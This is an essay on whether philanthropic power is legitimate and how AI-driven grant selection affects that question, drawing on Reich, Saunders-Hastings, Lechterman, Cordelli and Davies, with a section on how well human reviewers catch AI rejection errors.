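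The way a reviewer's task is set up affects how many AI errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more of the wrong suggestions. A foundation that requires a memo to overturn an AI rejection, but only a click to confirm one, should therefore expect its reviewers to overturn few of them.

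People do correct AI when they know the subject well. In Deep Funding, the programmers who maintain a project reviewed AI-suggested weights for the software it relies on, and typically changed four to seven of about 70. But an organiser usually sat with them or talked them through it on a call, which would be hard to repeat for thousands of grants. Quick readings like la Caixa's can miss a winner.

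Green proposed requiring institutions to prove that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. A foundation could test this with little effort. It could take 20 strong past proposals, with the applicants' permission, mix them in with the applications marked for rejection, and count how many of those 20 rejections the reviewers overturn. If they overturned only eight, the approval step would be failing more often than it worked. Reviewers would be more likely to catch the strong proposals if they recorded their own opinion before seeing the model's recommendation.

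Human review doesn't help if reviewers are afraid to disagree with the AI system. The foundation hires them, sets how many files they must finish in a day, and can replace anyone who sends too many applications to full review. To make reviewers independent, the foundation would have to give them fixed terms, let them send any application to full review without permission, and publish how often they did so.

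## Is such power legitimate, and does handing decisions to AI change the answer?

Even if a foundation protected its reviewers, published its errors and heard every appeal, people could still ask why one donor should decide how a country fights malaria. That question is about legitimacy, the right to hold power, and good results don't automatically settle it. A kind and competent king may govern well without anyone having chosen him. Political philosophers wrote little about philanthropy until recently, but four have since developed the main objections to donors' power.

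### The critics

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that large-scale giving is a use of power because it turns private wealth into public influence. In a democracy, power needs a justification that is compatible with citizens' equality. Foundations seem to lack one, since they answer to neither voters nor customers, may last forever and cost taxpayers money. But in *Just Giving* (2018), Reich argues that this same freedom from voters and customers can be useful. Politicians face elections and companies face competitors, so both tend to avoid risky projects that might take decades to produce results, while foundations can take them on. Reich concludes that foundations can be legitimate if they pay for long experiments on social problems and then offer the successful ones to the public, which may adopt or refuse them. He compared this process to an audition in a July 2026 debate,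 Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*

Reich gives less weight to another justification, that foundations add variety by paying for things a majority would not vote for. Many small donors could supply variety too, and rich people's tastes are not typical. It seems optimistic, though, to expect small donors to also pool their money for risky experiments like the malaria vaccine trials, which needed large sums years before anyone knew the result.

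A harder problem for Reich is that many foundations never submit their experiments for governments to adopt or reject. The Rockefeller Foundation's early health campaigns come close to his model, because governments could refuse them and were expected to take over the cost. The Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA) fits it badly, because it helped governments write seed laws while its own approach was still unproven.

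In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings, of Ohio State University, argues that democracy matters because it lets people deal with one another as equals. Donors can undermine that equality, even through a successful experiment, by taking over decisions that concern everyone or by substituting their own judgement for a competent adult's. Such paternalism can be wrong even if the recipient agrees to it and ends up better off. She concludes that donors should normally avoid gifts that keep them in control. In *Philanthropy vs. Charity* (2015), she praised the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly for letting recipients decide how to spend the money, and asked donors who want to keep control to justify it without relying on distrust.

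But some goods depend on somebody else's long-term plan. A village that received cash in 2005 could not have bought a malaria vaccine, because none existed yet. The vaccine trials also do not seem paternalistic if parents wanted their children protected. The charge of paternalism is stronger against AGRA, because many farmers' groups had asked for a different kind of help.

Theodore Lechterman, who teaches at IE University in Spain, objects in a published exchange with Saunders-Hastings that she doesn't say exactly which decisions concern everyone. He also argues that Americans could vote for a larger state and mostly don't, so perhaps they have approved philanthropy's role. Saunders-Hastings replies that people have to settle what counts as a public matter through debate, and that communities affected by donors' work in schools and hospitals do complain about it. Her example is the name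 above an art gallery's door, which might seem a private matter unless it is that of the Sacklers, whose company made the opioid OxyContin.

In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2021), Lechterman argues that major social outcomes are fully legitimate only if they result from decisions that citizens have authorised together. One such outcome is whether everyone gets basic schooling and health care. He concludes that public institutions should provide these essentials and make the decisions about them, even if a private donor would do the job well.

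Lechterman would keep philanthropy, and he supports public subsidies for gifts to things that justice does not require. To stop rich donors from dominating public debate, he proposes giving every citizen equal vouchers to donate to nonprofits that spread ideas, and selling extra vouchers at steadily rising prices. Suppose each voucher is worth $100 to the nonprofit, and the first extra one costs $100, the next $200 and so on. Ten extra vouchers would cost a donor $5,500 and deliver $1,000. A hundred would cost $505,000 and deliver $10,000.

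Saunders-Hastings asks how just and democratic public institutions must be before they can claim a monopoly on providing essentials. Lechterman accepts that donors may step in where governments fail, if they give the people affected some input and oversight and don't delay a public solution. This is sensible, but the exception is large, because much of the most disputed giving, such as the grants to WHO and to African farming, goes where governments have provided too little.

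Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher, doubts that the money is fully the donor's to give. Cordelli (2016), in *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy*, argues in roughly these steps:

1. People rightfully own everything they have left after tax only if their government secures what justice requires for everyone.
2. Many rich democracies don't do this. They leave gaps in basic education and health care, for example.
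3. Wealthy citizens usually gain from the gaps, because they pay less tax and can buy the services privately. Even those who don't gain share liability for what a democratic state does in their name.
4. They therefore owe compensation to the people who are harmed.
5. As she puts it, "Debtors cannot be choosers", so personal attachments should play no part in where the money goes.

People who lack urgent goods, such as primary schooling or maternity care, should come first, and governments should reserve tax deductions for causes like these. Recipients' preferences don't determine which goods to fund either, just as a creditor can't usually choose the currency of repayment. Her later chapter *The Duties of Private Donors* describes the duty as transitional, because public institutions should eventually take it over.

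A reader of Cordelli's essay objected that donors would give less if they lost the freedom to choose. That may be true, but it doesn't show that they owe less. A more troubling problem is that Cordelli's argument is hard to extend to people in other countries, because in the essay donors owe the debt to fellow citizens whom their own state has failed. An American donor would then have to fund American schools before Zambian midwives, unless a separate argument showed that Americans had also wronged Zambians. The size of the debt is hard to establish too, because nobody knows how large a particular fortune would be in a just society.

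### The defenders

Libertarians reject Cordelli's starting point. In their view, people who acquired their property fairly may give it to anyone willing to take it, and voluntary help is better than help paid for by taxes, because nobody is forced to contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) points out that this view also implies the state should not subsidise giving, which many donors would dislike. Subsidies, too, use some people's money for other people's purposes.

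Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, which helps to fund Asterisk, offered a milder version in the magazine's debate. He sees no sharp line between a huge grant and a small personal gift, because both donors are acting on their own vision of a good world. He thinks Reich's demand for public justification leaves individuals too little freedom. Reich answered that wanting to express one's values doesn't entitle anyone to tax subsidies and a perpetual endowment. He described Bill Gates watching a documentary about a foreign school curriculum while exercising and deciding to try it in the United States. Reich said that he also has ideas about education while exercising, but doesn't have Gates's money.

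The defence from liberty works well for a gift to a museum that people can choose not to visit, but it is much weaker for a pilot programme in a public school, where the children can't opt out and taxpayers cover part of the cost.

Other defenders point to the number of donors. Republican philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the American party) think people are unfree when someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person is kind. A charity with only one possible funder is unfree in this sense, but a charity with several can leave. In *Future Problem-Solving*, Palfrey (2025), president of the MacArthur Foundation, calls the range of views among donors one of philanthropy's great strengths. A review in Philanthropy Daily goes further and argues, against Reich, that real variety requires letting philanthropists follow their own highest ideals.

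This defence depends on donors having actual rivals, and Coefficient Giving has had few in AI safety. As a group, very rich donors also differ from the public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites American data from 2005 showing that high-income households gave a much smaller share of their donations to religious groups and charities for basic needs than households in general did.

Effective altruists put results for recipients first. Their argument goes back to Peter Singer, who wrote in 1972 that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond must wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people with money to spare must also help children dying far away. Effective altruists add that donors should look for the help that does the most good. In the debate, Berger applied this argument to democracy. People who need a malaria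 vaccine can't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies, so a donor who waits for a legitimate authority to act may be waiting for one that has no reason to help them.

This is the strongest reply to the critics, and Reich partly concedes it. He admits that his theory doesn't easily apply to a world without a global democracy, and he calls humanitarian giving a worthy second best, but says lasting solutions need the support of the recipient country's government. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan objects that effective altruists take political institutions as fixed and ask what one person can add, so they seldom try to change the institutions that keep people poor. Defenders also sometimes overstate what good results justify. A grant that saves thousands of children was worth making, but that doesn't mean the same donor should decide alone on the next one.

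### AI needs a goal

Plater and Shaker, in *Artificial Intelligence and Philanthropy*, trace the idea that computers might guide giving to a 1974 paper by the scientist Heinz von Foerster. But Reich, Saunders-Hastings, Lechterman and Cordelli do not appear to have written about AI systems that choose grants. The Stanford encyclopedia entry by the first three doesn't discuss AI. Applying their theories to AI-driven allocation therefore requires inference, and they might not accept the results.

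Rhodri Davies, a British writer on philanthropy, imagined "philgorithms" in *Would AI be good or bad for philanthropy?* (2022). These would match data on needs with data on what works, leaving no role for human choice. Davies expected people and AI to work together instead, which he called "centaur philanthropy" after the chess teams in which a person and a computer together beat a computer alone. Chess engines have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves their moves. The case for keeping people in grantmaking therefore shouldn't depend on their being more accurate than AI.

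Davies (2024), writing mainly about online giving platforms in *Guided Choices*, argues that any system that recommends gifts must pursue some goal, and that no goal is neutral. A system designed to satisfy donors would probably favour famous charities, because those already get most of the money. A system designed to do the most good would need a common measure of good, and people disagree about what that is. Effective altruism supplies one, but a platform that adopted it would be taking sides. Davies suggests that the United Nations' development goals might have more legitimacy, since governments agreed on them, but admits that they aren't objective either.

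Better data can't remove the problem. Suppose two projects each cost $1 million. A clinic would save 200 lives, and a school programme would give 5,000 girls an extra year of education. The clinic ranks higher only if saving a life counts for more than 25 years of schooling. Researchers could improve both estimates, but they couldn't learn from the data how many years of schooling should count as much as a life. The United Nations' goals include both health and education but set no rate of exchange between them. If the donor doesn't choose a rate, the choice falls to whoever built or trained the AI system.

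### Accuracy and the right to decide

More accurate allocation would not answer Lechterman's objection, because his argument applies even to private donors who do the job well. If an AI system spent a foundation's malaria money perfectly, the citizens of the affected countries would still not have agreed to put malaria ahead of ordinary clinics, and they could not switch the system off.

Accuracy would, however, make Lechterman's principle harder to follow. If a donor's system could save twice as many children as the health ministry with the same money, more children would die if the decision were left to the ministry. Lechterman allows donors to step in where governments fail, and almost any government might seem to be failing when compared with a very capable system. Donors could then treat an exception meant to be temporary as permanent.

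The question of legitimacy would be different if a legislature adopted the system and could repeal it. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman asks how far societies should automate political decisions, and cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. But support for automating some politicians' jobs gives a private donor no authority to automate grants. Lechterman's review of Saunders-Hastings warns that wider access to AI and more public input can leave undemocratic power in place. By the same reasoning, a foundation that invited comments on its system's instructions would still control the system.

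Cordelli's theory leaves the most room for AI. She wants donors to ignore their attachments and help the people furthest below a decent minimum. Software might follow that rule more faithfully than a billionaire attached to his old university. But a donor who can choose the rule and withdraw it a year later still has plenty of discretion, so a public body would probably have to set it. Current models might also weigh the wrong factors, such as drinking, which counted against people in Lukk's experiment but doesn't reduce what they are owed.

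The effective altruist defence gains most if AI improves results, but there is little evidence so far that it does. Even a system that looks accurate on 99% of proposals could lose most of the benefit if it removes the unusual ones. Berger said in the debate that perhaps 1% of the bets in a portfolio may produce nearly all its value.

### Many donors with one adviser

A vaccine trial is still an experiment if an AI system chose it, because researchers compare people who got the vaccine with people who didn't. But Reich's defence also needs foundations to try different things. If ten foundations ask the same model which ideas to test, they may fund ten projects that all rest on one guess about what is promising. Models that favour ideas similar to past winners would weaken his defence most, because it depends on foundations backing work that governments and companies neglect.

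AI could also make the public's judgment of a foundation's project less independent. Suppose a model picks a teaching method for a foundation to try, then writes the evaluation, and the education ministry later asks the same model whether to adopt the method. If the model is wrong about what makes teaching good, the error could go uncorrected at all three stages. No such case is known, and a ministry could prevent it by commissioning its own evaluation.

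Davies (2022) raises the possibility that simulations of society could become good enough to replace real trials. Replacing them would remove much of Reich's reason for having foundations. A simulation might predict whether a teaching method would raise test scores, but parents would still have to decide whether they wanted it.

The defence based on many rival donors is weakened most when those donors rely on the same AI model, because a charity can escape one donor's whims only if another might judge it differently. The model's developer could also change every donor's answer at once with an update, perhaps without knowing that the charity exists. Palfrey would like a public AI tool to rank possible solutions to climate change, but warns that relying on a single system for such decisions might be dangerous.

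AI need not weaken the liberty-based defence of philanthropy, because donors have always been free to hire advisers. The defence is weaker when donors don't notice the advice. Davies worries about "hyper-nudges", online prompts that adapt to each user's behaviour and are hard to spot or avoid. If a donor follows one without realising it, Berger can hardly defend the gift as an expression of the donor's own vision.

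### Is a machine's paternalism better or worse?

Saunders-Hastings's objection to paternalism would still apply if an AI system made the decisions, because a donor who installs the system and makes recipients follow its judgement is overriding theirs. Suppose the Zambian clinics ask for money to train midwives and the system offers them an ambulance instead. The donor would be overriding the clinics' choice even if the ambulance saved more mothers.

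In some ways this might be easier to bear than a programme officer's control, because the clinics' director wouldn't have to flatter anyone or worry about making a bad impression at dinner. But the director could explain to an officer why an ambulance is useless on roads that flood for four months a year, and the officer might be persuaded. A system could also take the point into account if the foundation gave applicants a way to raise it.

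A donor could also use AI to give up some control. A system might find the poorest households in a district and send each of them $1,000 with no conditions. The families would choose how to spend the money, though the donor would still have decided who qualified.

The greater danger is that AI makes it affordable for donors to control recipients in detail. Recipients now keep some of their freedom only because donors can't afford to supervise them closely. A grant officer who oversees forty clinics may visit each one once a year and has to leave most decisions to the people who work there. An AI system could check every invoice, release the money weekly and stop payments whenever a clinic departed from the plan.
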